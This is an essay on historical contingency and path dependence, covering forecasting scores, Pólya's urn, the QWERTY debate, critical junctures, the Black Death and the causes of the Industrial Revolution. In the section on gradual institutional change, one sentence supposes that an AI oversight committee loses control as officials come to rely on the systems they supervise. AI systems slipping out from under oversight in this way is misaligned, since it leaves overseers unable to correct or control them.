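The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the prediction is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A historian who is 80 per cent sure that a file contains an order scores 0.04 if the order is there and 0.64 if it isn't. A historian who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so confidence improves the score only for historians who are right often enough.

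So far, this is mostly a plan. Gill and colleagues report no tournament results, and the war debts are a single example from a co-author's own research. They also recommend habits that have improved estimates in other fields, such as making a guess, assuming it is wrong, and guessing again from different premises. They leave open whether these habits would help historians, and whether historians with one big theory would do worse than those who draw on many.

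Even a successful retrodiction tournament would not remove all hindsight. A participant guessing what a Soviet official wrote in 1988 hasn't seen the document but knows that the Soviet Union collapsed three years later. A good record of guessing what happened is also only indirect evidence of good judgement about what would have happened if a decision had gone differently, which is what we need to judge whether the decision was decisive.

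Some counterfactuals have consequences that historians can look for in documents. Levy argues that if the summer of 1914 had passed peacefully, German leaders would have sought another pretext for war. If so, the general staff's papers from earlier crises might show officers already discussing one. A historian could state how likely that is before reading the papers, although an air raid on Potsdam in April 1945 destroyed most of the Prussian army's records.

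## When does a choice become hard to reverse?

Historians can see only afterwards whether a decision's effects lasted, but they also need to explain why some choices last and others fade. Economists and political scientists look for an explanation in *path dependence*, a process in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely.

### Pólya's urn

George Pólya, a Hungarian mathematician, studied the simplest model of such a process in the 1920s. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of drawing red rises from a half to two-thirds.

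Suppose that the urn holds N balls, of which r are red. After one more draw, the expected share of red is

(r/N) × (r + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − r/N) × r/(N + 1) = r/N

On average, then, a draw leaves the share unchanged, so the best forecast of the final share is always the present one. That forecast becomes (r + 1)/(N + 1) after a red draw and r/(N + 1) after a blue one. The difference, 1/(N + 1), measures how much the draw matters.

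For the first draw, N is 2. The expected final share of red becomes two-thirds after a red ball and one-third after a blue one, a difference of one third. When the urn holds 100 balls, the difference is 1/101, or about one percentage point. The rule is the same, but each new ball is now a much smaller fraction of the total.

The final share of red can be anything from almost none to almost all. After two draws, having drawn no reds, one red or two reds is equally likely, and every possible number of reds stays equally likely however long the drawing goes on. But within each urn, the share of red settles down. If an urn reaches 50 balls of each colour, there is about a 95 per cent chance that its final share of red will be between 40 and 60 per cent.

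No single draw decides the result, not even the first. If the first ball is red, blue still ends up in the majority one time in four. Anyone who knows the rules can tell that the early draws matter most, but not which colour they will favour. In real life, though, people seldom know whether they are near the start of such a process.

### Typewriters and railways

Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, studied markets in which a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. He traced these *increasing returns* to four sources. When a product has large fixed costs, the cost per unit falls as the producer sells more. Makers and users learn from experience. Users benefit when other people choose a compatible product. And people may choose a product because they expect it to win, which helps it win.

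In Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, customers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each also gains from earlier adoptions. If a customer likes B better by an amount d and gains s from every earlier adopter of the same technology, that customer will still choose A once

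A's lead over B > d/s

If d is ten times s, both kinds of customer choose A once it leads by eleven, and from then on its lead can only grow. This is *lock-in*, a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave. Before then, the lead rises and falls at random, like the score in a coin-tossing game. If the two technologies are evenly matched, it takes 121 customers on average for one of them to get eleven ahead. Arthur concluded that chance can lock a market into a technology that is not the best one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not get it out.

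The economic historian Paul David thought this had happened to the keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the gunmakers E. Remington and Sons began making a typewriter in 1873. Its inventor, Christopher Latham Sholes, had rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Remington's mechanics finished the layout, putting all the letters of "type writer" in the top row so that salesmen could quickly type the name for customers. By the start of the 1880s, there were probably little more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Other makers soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, and some offered a more sensible keyboard. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

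David's explanation was touch typing, which came in during the late 1880s and which people first learned on Remington's keyboard. Typists had a reason to learn the layout that most offices owned, and the more typists knew it, the more reason offices had to buy it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adopted the layout that typists already knew.

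He believed the industry had settled too early on the wrong system. In the 1930s, August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented a keyboard that he claimed was faster. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard. *Typing Errors*, the two economists' 1996 article in *Reason*, discusses a Navy study that compared the two. Fourteen typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak's keyboard, a much larger gain than 18 others made with more training on QWERTY. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY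 group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and according to Earle Strong, a later researcher, Dvorak ran this one himself.

Strong carried out a more careful test for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to match their old QWERTY speed. But *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a more sympathetic account, gives an average of 52 hours for the Navy's typists. Strong then had a matched group practise on QWERTY while the Dvorak group continued training, and the QWERTY group improved faster. The groups were small, with ten typists each, and a test on experienced typists can't show which keyboard a beginner should learn. Even so, the case that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard looks weak.

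Such a mistake is also hard to produce in the laboratory. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes an experiment, published in 2009, in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets where people stayed with an inferior product and found none. This is useful evidence about choices between clearly better and worse products, but a short experiment can't reproduce decades of learning and investment.

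In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that people often confuse. The first is that a past choice still binds us, though it was as good as any other. The second is that the choice turned out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. The third is that people knew of a feasible, better alternative at the time and failed to take it. Only the third describes an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare because somebody can usually profit by correcting them. For example, the owner of a better product can offer training or a low price to win its first customers.

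This is a strong objection to the claim that markets are often stuck with bad products, but it hardly affects the claim that early choices last. If several keyboards are about equally good, quality can't explain why a layout from the 1870s is still on phones, which have no typebars. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability calculations and electronic searches to examine QWERTY's origins and found strong support for David and Arthur's view that particular historical circumstances shaped it. Liebowitz and Margolis can still reply that QWERTY lasted because no rival was good enough to be worth the trouble of switching. That seems right, and it means the trouble of switching protects an established arrangement from slightly better rivals but not from much better ones.

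How hard a choice is to reverse depends partly on whether people can act together. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, explains that new railways nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred a different one. After that, no company wanted to change by itself. Yet in 1886, railway companies in the American South agreed on a date to change together. Over two days, their workers moved one rail three inches inwards along more than 11,000 miles of track. A choice that has lasted for decades can therefore still be reversed quickly. Anyone who claims that advanced AI, or anything else, will lock in a choice has to explain what would stop people from making an agreement like this.

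### Critical junctures

Governments and laws share some properties with keyboards. David (1994) argued in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that a shared past gives people matching expectations that let them coordinate without anyone in charge. He also compared an organisation's codes and channels of information to durable equipment. Officials who have spent years learning one system of rules are much like typists who have learned one keyboard.

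But political scientists who borrowed the idea usually focus on a few powerful people who may choose for everyone, rather than on thousands of small choices that add up, as in the urn. Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Chance encounters give one side a lead, and eventually everyone uses it. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, point out that governments in Europe often chose the side. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the Continent.

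Capoccia and Kelemen define a *critical juncture* as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The usual constraints loosen, so leaders have more options, and their choices limit the options of later leaders. A juncture is always critical for a particular institution, so a year that transforms a country's party system may leave its courts or schools much as they were.

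To compare junctures, they propose two measures. One is how far the probability of the outcome rises during the juncture. The other is how long the effect lasts relative to the juncture itself. One month that shapes the next fifty years has a ratio of 600, while a decade that shapes the next fifty has a ratio of 5. They combine the two measures in a score:

(P₁ − P₀)/(1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The logarithm, ln, reduces 600 to 6.4 and 5 to 1.6, which keeps events from scoring highly just because they are old. Raising the probability from 10 to 60 per cent gives the first part of the formula a value of 0.33, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent gives 0.05. Nobody has such exact probabilities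 for the past, and Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to thinking rather than something historians should calculate.

A rise in probability during a certain month doesn't show that anyone's choice caused it, and a historian still needs a counterfactual to show that. The ratio is also higher when the historian dates the turning point more narrowly. If the decisive month came at the end of a three-year crisis and the historian counts the whole crisis, the ratio drops from 600 to about 17.

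Their first example is Germany in January 1933, which the American historian Henry Ashby Turner studied in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996). Turner argued that a return to full democracy was no longer possible that month, but a military government still was. Hitler's party had lost votes in the most recent national election, the army could have kept order, and many officers disliked him. Turner counted barely a dozen people whose decisions mattered, and he concluded from the documents that they were free to choose. That month led to a regime that lasted twelve years, 144 times as long.

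This is one of the best cases for a decisive moment, because the alternative was real and few people controlled the choice. But the dozen men were choosing only between kinds of authoritarian rule, after years of economic and political crisis had removed better options. The regime could still be removed, and foreign armies destroyed it in 1945, but much of what it had done was irreversible.

Capoccia and Kelemen's other example is the legal system of the European Union. Article 177 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A junior German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty didn't foresee its effects. National judges kept sending the Court cases, and it used them to build European law until the treaties worked almost like a constitution.

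Lawyers pay more attention to the Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964, which let individuals rely on European law and put it above national law. Capoccia and Kelemen consider these rulings less important because the Court had a lasting interest in strengthening European law and plenty of cases in which to do it, so it might well have established the same principles later. The principles were not accepted everywhere until 1979. If this account is right, people at the time would have had trouble identifying the important moment, because it involved what looked like a technical clause.

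### Junctures that end without change

A critical juncture need not lead to change. Capoccia and Kelemen count a period as critical even if leaders restored an institution they had a real chance to transform. Capoccia had earlier studied European democracies that survived serious threats between the world wars, including Finland. In February 1932, armed supporters of the far-right Lapua movement gathered at Mäntsälä and demanded that the Finnish government resign. President Svinhufvud, a conservative whom many of them respected, told them over the radio to go home. The army stayed loyal, and the rising collapsed within days.

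Finland remained a democracy, so a historian who looks only for changes of regime would miss Mäntsälä. Leaving out such cases would distort any estimate of how often crises alter history. If ten democracies faced a similar threat and three fell, someone who studied only those three would conclude that such threats always succeed, and would not see what the other seven did differently.

### Where the outcome comes from

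The sociologist James Mahoney reserves the term "path dependence" for sequences that begin with a contingent event, one that theory could not have predicted from the starting conditions. After that, each step follows much more regularly from the one before. This excludes cases in which the starting conditions already determined the result. ASA Comparative-Historical Sociology's *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* similarly treats an event as critical only if it was both contingent and causally important. For example, a ruling that the European Court would soon have made anyway could be important without being contingent.

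Hillel Soifer, an American political scientist, argued in 2012 that a critical juncture needs two sorts of condition. *Permissive* conditions loosen the old constraints and make change possible for a time. *Productive* conditions determine what change occurs and what then lasts. An economic collapse may discredit a government, for example, but it doesn't determine whether socialists or generals replace it. If permissive conditions occur without productive ones, the opportunity for change is missed.

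In a 2010 article, Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, also political scientists, gave the name *critical antecedents* to conditions before a juncture that combine with what happens during it to produce the long-term result. Two countries may go through the same crisis with different results because their earlier conditions differed. Historians can then attribute less of the result to choices made during the crisis, though those choices may still matter. For example, a strong army and a divided opposition may make a coup possible, but a general can still decide not to attempt one.

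### The Black Death in west and east

The Black Death reached Sicily in 1347 and killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within about six years. Labour was suddenly scarce, so survivors could demand better terms. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the aftermath as a leading example of a critical juncture.

The English government tried to hold wages at their earlier level with an ordinance in 1349 and a statute in 1351. Many employers paid more anyway because they needed the workers. An uprising in 1381 failed, but over the next century most English serfs became free tenants or wage earners. In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually tightened their control. Acemoglu and Robinson report that workers in Mecklenburg, in north-eastern Germany, owed their lords a few days of unpaid labour a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550, and three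 days a week by 1600.

They argue that the two regions differed only slightly before the plague. Eastern lords were somewhat stronger and better organised, and western towns were somewhat larger and more independent. The labour shortage turned these small differences into large ones. They treat the growing freedom of western workers as one of the steps that led to the Industrial Revolution.

The American historian Robert Brenner had used the same comparison in 1976 to argue against historians who explained the medieval economy mainly by population size. If a shortage of workers were enough to free the peasants, he wrote, it should have freed them in the east as well. When workers are scarce, they have a reason to ask for more, but lords also have a reason to use force. Brenner thought the result depended on who was stronger. Western villagers had managed common fields and bargained with their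 lords for centuries, while many eastern villages were newer settlements that lords had helped to organise, with weaker traditions of self-government.

Michael Postan and John Hatcher, two historians of medieval England, replied to Brenner that they had never treated population as the only cause. Heide Wunder, a German historian, denied that eastern villages had been as weak as he claimed and pointed to communal institutions much like those in the west. Her objection is more damaging, because Brenner's explanation depends on eastern villages having been weaker. Other historians stress the western demand for grain, which grew in the sixteenth century and gave eastern lords near the Baltic a new reason to require unpaid labour.

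The comparison also assumes that the plague hit both regions about equally hard. In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues tested this with ancient pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands, which shows where farmland turned back into scrub and forest. Farming declined sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France and Italy, but continued or expanded in much of Poland and the Baltic region. Pollen is indirect evidence of deaths, since survivors might have kept the best land in use. But if fewer people died in the east, the two regions did not go through the same crisis.

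The plague probably did speed the decline of serfdom in England, but it seems unlikely that it also fixed the opposite result in the east. In Mecklenburg, the great increase in unpaid labour came between 150 and 250 years after the plague, so many other events had time to shape the result. If the juncture was not just the plague but lasted until 1600, it was too long to be a juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense.

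In Soifer's terms, the labour shortage was a permissive condition, and the balance of power between lords and peasants was a productive one. Because that balance existed before the plague, it was also a critical antecedent. This gives little support to a decisive-moment plot, because nobody chose the plague and no small group decided the response to it. The English wage laws come closest to a decision by a few powerful people, and they failed to stop the change.

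### Change without a crisis

Wolfgang Streeck, a German sociologist, and Kathleen Thelen, an American political scientist, doubt that lasting change usually needs a crisis. In their introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), they argue that small steps often transform institutions, and that institutions often survive wars and revolutions with surprisingly little change.

They describe several ways this happens. In *layering*, people add new rules beside the old ones. A government might introduce private pension accounts without touching the public pension, and the new scheme gradually becomes the more important of the two. In *drift*, a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. The US federal minimum wage, for instance, rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and had not changed fifteen years later, though inflation had reduced its value by about a third. In *conversion*, people use an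 existing institution for a new purpose.

Thelen's main example of conversion is German vocational training. An 1897 law gave organisations of independent craftsmen the power to train and certify apprentices, partly because the government wanted a conservative counterweight to the socialist labour movement. Trade unions later won a share in running the system and became some of its strongest supporters. The system survived two world wars, hyperinflation, Nazi rule and foreign occupation. Much of the change in training happened between the political turning points of 1918, 1933 and 1945, so someone who looked only at those years would miss it.

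This seriously challenges the idea that choices persist, as well as the importance of crises. An institution may last for a century while its users reverse its original purpose. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee could likewise keep its members and formal powers but lose control as officials came to rely on the systems they were supposed to supervise.

Capoccia and Kelemen accept that gradual steps can transform an institution, and they regard critical junctures as rare. They also distinguish junctures from tipping points, where pressure builds for a long time and then produces a sudden change. When a dam bursts after years of rising water, the events of the final minute explain little. Gradual change and critical junctures can therefore each explain different cases. A historian can test which explanation fits a case by looking at what happened between the supposed turning points. If most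 of the change happened then, the crisis explains less than it was thought to.

English serfdom fits the gradual view quite well. The rebels of 1381 made Richard II promise to abolish it, but he withdrew the promise within weeks. Parliament never passed a general law to end it. Lords who needed tenants let one obligation after another lapse, often replacing labour with rent, until by about 1600 hardly any serfs remained. Prussia, by contrast, abolished its centuries-old serfdom by royal edict in 1807, after Napoleon had defeated its army. Officials prepared the edict within a few months, but the state took decades to settle what the peasants owed their former lords.

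## Was the Industrial Revolution bound to happen?

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the end of English serfdom as one step towards the Industrial Revolution. Between about 1760 and 1830, British manufacturers began to spin cotton by machine, smelt most of their iron with coke instead of charcoal, and drive machinery with steam. Earlier periods of growth had eventually ended, but the growth that followed these changes did not. Growth in Britain and Sweden has averaged about 1.5 per cent a year over the past 200 years, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). That is enough to make the average person about twenty times richer.

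People who ask whether the Industrial Revolution had to happen may be asking whether sustained growth would have begun somewhere in the world, why it began in Britain, or why it began in the late eighteenth century. Growth might have been almost certain to begin somewhere even if Britain was lucky to be first.

### Crafts and the football match

By the 1970s, historians had offered many explanations for why England industrialised before France, including French landholding, English personality and a shortage of wood. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1977, the British economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued that nobody could answer the question of why England came first. He compared England's lead to a famous football result, the 2–0 win by Walsall, a small third-division club, over Arsenal in the 1932–33 FA Cup.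 A good reporter could explain how Walsall won that day, but the result doesn't show that Walsall had the better team.

Many historians at the time considered two inventions of the 1760s decisive. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once by hand, and Richard Arkwright's water frame spun cotton by water power. To find out which conditions brought such inventions forward, an economist would like to estimate an equation of this kind:

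Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + e

Y is the date at which a country makes the inventions. The Xs are conditions such as wages or scientific knowledge, each b measures how much a condition speeds or delays the inventions, and e covers everything else, including luck. But there was only one first industrial revolution, which is not enough to estimate any of the b values. Countries that industrialised later don't help much, because they could copy Britain. Some conditions that historians praise because England had them may have held England back.

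Crafts saw invention as a search. People search harder when they expect a larger reward, but they can't know what they will find or when. An early success makes further successes more likely. Britain's clear lead in 1790 therefore doesn't prove that Britain had the better chance in 1740.

A simple model, which is not in Crafts's paper, separates the three questions. Suppose that Britain has a chance b of making the decisive inventions in any year, and France has a chance f. Then

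P(Britain is first) = b/(b + f)

P(one of them succeeds within T years) = 1 − e^(−(b + f)T)

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If b is 3 per cent and f is 2 per cent, Britain wins 60 per cent of the time, but the chance that one of the two succeeds within a century is over 99 per cent. The date is much less certain, and could easily be anywhere from two to 46 years after the start. These rates are invented, but Crafts made the same distinction. He thought one could argue that in 1700 the inventions were almost certain to appear somewhere by 1800.

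He went slightly too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about the odds beforehand from the result, because a single result is still weak evidence. Suppose we think it equally likely that Britain's chance was twice France's or half of it. Once we learn that Britain won, the probability of the first possibility rises from a half to two-thirds.

The argument also depends on France having been a serious rival, and in many ways it was. Crafts used estimates by the American economist Walt Rostow, in which total production rose 69 per cent in France and 67 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1780. France granted more patents than England in the first half of the century, and French inventors came very close to inventing the jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. But France had nearly three times as many people, and by the same estimates Britain used about 0.8 pounds of cotton per person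 in 1780, against 0.4 in France.

David Landes, an American historian who credited the British with greater technical skill, objected in a 1994 article that small accidents can't explain changes this big. Crafts answered, and Landes replied in *Some further thoughts on accident in history* (1995). By then Crafts had moved closer to Landes's view. In *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?* (1995), he accepted that modern growth theory would imply more potential in Britain than in France, but he argued that a few great inventions came as shocks from outside the economy and that the timing of faster growth was still hard to explain.

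Landes's principle is doubtful as a general rule, because small early differences can grow, as they do in Pólya's urn. But Britain was ahead in more than cotton. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709, and Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Crafts suggested that many later British innovations followed from the decisive ones in cotton, but these two came half a century before the cotton innovations. If coke, steam and cotton had been independent races between two equal rivals, Britain would have had a one in eight chance of winning all three. They weren't independent, but three successes make it harder to believe that luck explains all of it.

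### A thousand runs of the eighteenth century

In *Why England?*, Voigtländer and Voth (2006) tried to measure how much luck mattered. They built a model economy in which good harvests leave people with more money for manufactured goods. Manufacturers then install more equipment, workers find ways to improve it, and productivity rises. But if population grows too fast, the gain disappears.

They started the model with English conditions in 1700 and ran it 1,000 times over 150 years, with random harvests. In the median run, manufacturing employed 49 per cent of workers by 1850 (the model has only farming and manufacturing). Britain actually did better than in most of the runs, so it was somewhat lucky. With French conditions, the average share was 36.5 per cent, and France had a less than 25 per cent chance of moving into manufacturing faster than Britain. With Chinese conditions, even the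 best run was well below Britain's performance.

They then changed one condition at a time. Giving England a Chinese birth rate cut manufacturing's share from 49 to under 5 per cent. Starting from Chinese incomes but keeping English birth rates cut it to 28 per cent. Removing England's poor relief made almost no difference.

A number for Crafts's claim is useful, but this one depends on the model. Weather is the only source of chance in the model, which leaves out wars, kings and inventors, so it may understate how much chance mattered. The result for China depends on a birth rate of 4 per cent a year, taken from just before Chinese birth rates began their modern fall. The demographers James Lee and Wang Feng have argued that Chinese couples had long limited births within marriage. If so, the model underestimates China's chances.

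### How sudden was it?

Rostow wrote in 1960 that Britain had gone through a "take-off" into sustained growth between 1783 and 1802. Estimates by Crafts and the economic historian Knick Harley undermined this claim. Economists calculate national growth by averaging the growth of different industries according to their size, and older estimates had given too much weight to the few that grew fastest. For example, if cotton output grows by 8 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent, total growth is 2.4 per cent when cotton makes up a fifth of the economy, but 1.35 per cent when it makes up a twentieth.

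Voigtländer and Voth set these estimates beside one by another economic historian, Charles Feinstein:

| Growth of British output per year | Feinstein (1981) | Crafts (1985) | Crafts and Harley (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1801–1831 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1831–1860 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Estimates of productivity growth, meaning output growth that doesn't come from using more workers or equipment, fell much further. For 1801–1831, Feinstein estimated 1.3 per cent a year, while Crafts and Harley estimated 0.35. Between 1760 and 1800, population grew almost as fast as output, so the average person gained very little. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, notes a long delay before steam had any significant effect on productivity.

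Slower growth after 1760 also means that Britain must already have been fairly rich in 1760, given its known income in the nineteenth century. The revision therefore means historians must also explain how Britain gained that wealth in earlier centuries, when it had few machines.

Some historians concluded that there had been no Industrial Revolution. The American economic historian Joel Mokyr disagrees in *Editor's Introduction*, an essay from the late 1990s. He points out that cotton output and patents grew much faster than national income, and that no test can determine which measures the revolution. An industry can also transform Lancashire while it is still too small to affect the national average much. He thinks the change was revolutionary because it lasted. But Mokyr accepts that the process was slow, and writes that economic revolutions "do not have their Bastille Days or their Lenins".

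### Coal, colonies and the Yangzi delta

Historians call the growing gap in wealth between western Europe and Asia the *Great Divergence*, after a 2000 book by the American historian Kenneth Pomeranz. He argued that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. Both regions had busy markets and productive farms but were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. In his view, Britain escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its industries and American colonies that supplied cotton and sugar. China's main coalfields were in the north, far from the delta. Pomeranz estimated that replacing the American cotton Britain used in 1830 with wool would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture.

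This account includes a good deal of luck, because nobody decided where the coal would be. The colonies, however, depended on thousands of decisions that people made over more than two centuries.

Evidence on incomes has weakened Pomeranz's claim that the two regions were level for so long. Voigtländer and Voth cite Robert Allen, Jean-Pascal Bassino and colleagues, who found that English wages were perhaps twice as high as Chinese wages and that only poorer parts of Europe, such as Milan, had wages as low as China's. Rice and other grains were cheap in China, so workers' diets differed less than their pay. But Chinese workers' pay bought far less cloth and metalware, which matters more for the growth of industry. In 1700, about 13 per cent of people in England lived in towns, compared with 9 per cent in France and 6 per cent in China.

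Merchants and Mechanics' *The Great Divergence* (2018) dates the gap in productivity from about 1700 and traces it to farming, where the number of Chinese peasants grew faster than the land they could work. In a 2018 study of national incomes, Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Li concluded that by 1750 the gap between Britain and China was too wide for even the richest Chinese region to have closed it. Pomeranz has since accepted a somewhat earlier date than the one in his book.

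These findings also bear on how likely China was to industrialise first. *The origins of the Great Divergence*, the economist Branko Milanovic's essay on the Dutch historian Peer Vries, covers the disagreement. Pomeranz and historians who share his view think that in 1750 China had about the same chance as western Europe. Vries puts China's chance at "nil", partly because its labour was cheap while energy and credit were expensive. Equal odds are hard to defend if China was already much poorer, but "nil" is a strong claim when there is only one history to judge from.

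### Did high wages make machines pay?

The economic historian Robert Allen attributes Britain's lead to prices. He argues that wages in eighteenth-century Britain were unusually high and coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to replace workers with machines and fuel. According to a summary of Allen's book in The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, Newcomen's steam engine wasted so much coal that its first buyers were coal mines. Allen calculated that buying a spinning jenny would have earned about 38 per cent a year in England but only 2.5 per cent in France.

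If he is right, few French spinners would have had reason to buy a jenny even if the French inventors who nearly built one had succeeded. On his account, chance could have played only a small part in which country industrialized first, but a larger part in how Britain came to have those prices. Allen is more skeptical of cultural explanations. In his *Keynes Lecture in Economics*, he points out that African and Asian farmers also responded to economic conditions when they chose their crops.

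Other historians dispute Allen's wage figures. Judy Stephenson found that records of London building work show what contractors charged, and that the labourers received perhaps 20 to 30 per cent less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that women and children who spun by hand earned little, and that their pay had not risen much before the jenny appeared. Ugo Gragnolati and two colleagues argued that the jenny would also have been profitable in France if spinners had used it to make more yarn rather than to work shorter hours. Allen has defended his figures against all three. The evidence on spinners is the most damaging, because a machine that saves cheap labour saves little money, but it does not affect his argument about coal and steam engines.

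### Craftsmen, merchants and the fall of Rome

Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, gives more weight to what people knew. He argues that earlier inventions led to little further progress because people knew that a technique worked but not why. From the seventeenth century, European scientists and craftsmen shared more of their knowledge, so a discovery could lead to a better machine, and that machine to new discoveries. His argument is mainly about why growth continued.

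In a published lecture, *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, Mokyr (2021) attributes Britain's lead to its craftsmen. An inventor's idea was useless until someone could build the machine and keep it running. In the 1790s, a Frenchman named Senot designed a lathe for cutting screws a few years before the English engineer Henry Maudslay did, but nobody built Senot's machine. Mokyr guesses that such highly skilled people made up about 2 per cent of Britain's workforce, which would still be tens of thousands of people.

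Mokyr also reports that Britain produced about 44 per cent of the major inventions between 1750 and 1825, so more than half came from elsewhere. This supports his view that the Industrial Revolution was a European event in which Britain took the lead. The figure also makes it more likely that growth would have begun somewhere in Europe without Britain, although he leaves that question open.

Deirdre McCloskey, an American economic historian, doubts that any material advantage explains the Industrial Revolution. In a draft chapter of *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010), *Transport or Other Domestic Reshufflings Didn't Cause It*, she argues that economic historians have not found a single material factor that British industrialisation required. Germany, Italy and Russia industrialised by finding substitutes for some of the conditions that Britain had. Her own explanation is that people in north-western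 Europe began to respect merchants and inventors and to leave them free to try new things, though respect is much harder to measure than a material factor such as the price of coal. In later work, she attributes this change in attitudes to a series of largely accidental events, including the Reformation and the Dutch revolt against Spain. Her account leaves plenty of room for chance, but spreads it over more than two centuries.

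The economist Gregory Clark gives accidents a smaller role. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), he argued that for centuries rich English families had more surviving children than poor ones, and that those children spread habits of work and saving, and perhaps genes, through the rest of society. History Today's *The Industrial Revolution* objects that some of the upper classes also had larger families in many other European countries and in China. Clark did compare England with China and Japan, and thought the rich had less of an advantage in surviving children there. But such a slow process can hardly explain why growth began in the 1780s rather than a century earlier or later.

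In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel points to an even older cause, arguing that Europe's great advantage was that nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. Competing states had to tolerate merchants and inventors, who could otherwise leave for a rival country. Scheidel examines several occasions when someone might have reunited most of Europe, and concludes that small changes to events would rarely have been enough to make it happen. For example, the Mongols left Hungary in 1242 after their ruler died, but Scheidel thinks poor pasture and stone castles would have stopped them further west anyway.

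His argument helps explain why Europe had a better chance than China. But Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, so its division can't explain why the revolution happened when it did.

### Many circumstances but no decisive moment

None of these explanations depends on one person or one decision, but several imply that history could have gone differently. A thought experiment shows how both can be true. Suppose someone tosses 101 coins and the outcome depends on whether most land heads. The two outcomes are equally likely, but turning over one particular coin changes the outcome only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. Even when the result is 51 heads to 50 tails, each of the 51 heads was equally necessary, so there is no reason to single out one of them.

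The economist Chris Blattman wonders whether China might have industrialised first if a tree had fallen on the inventor of the steam engine. He expects historians to reply that several people in Britain were inventing steam engines, and they probably would. But he thinks this still leaves a lot of room for chance.

Jack Goldstone, an American sociologist, comes closer than most to identifying a decisive moment. In a chapter of *Unmaking the West*, he asks whether the world would be modern if William of Orange's invasion of England had failed in 1688. William, a Dutch Protestant, took the throne from the Catholic James II. Goldstone suggests that if James had won, England might have moved closer to Catholic France and lost the culture of experimental science that helped produce the steam engine. Mokyr raises a similar possibility about a Spanish Armada victory in 1588.

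The change Goldstone imagines is small, since it was an east wind that carried William's fleet down the Channel in November 1688 and kept James's ships in the Thames estuary. But for the consequences he describes to follow, James and his heirs would also have had to survive any later revolt and suppress science rather than fund it as Louis XIV did in France. Newton had already published his *Principia* in 1687, and in 1690 Denis Papin, a French Protestant working in Germany, described how steam could move a piston. A failed invasion might have deprived Britain of its lead, but it is less likely to have kept the whole world from industrialising.

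William was thinking about a war with France, not about industry. Even if his success was necessary for the Industrial Revolution, nobody in 1688 could have known that.

A world-history textbook from Macmillan includes the question of what would have happened if China had continued its great ocean voyages after 1433. The Ming court had sent enormous fleets as far as East Africa before it stopped them. More voyages would still have left China far from building factories, but the case shows how one government could end the expeditions for the whole country. In Europe, by contrast, Columbus went to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. If Scheidel is right, Europe's divisions gave it a better chance of growth and also made it harder for any one ruler to prevent that growth.

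## Does technology advance whatever people decide?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and societies have to adapt to it. Its strongest form holds that inventions arrive when conditions are ripe, and that no ruler, company or inventor can do much about it. This is close to the opposite of a plot that turns on one decision. If it is true, when a committee votes to stop work on a machine, somebody else will do the work instead.

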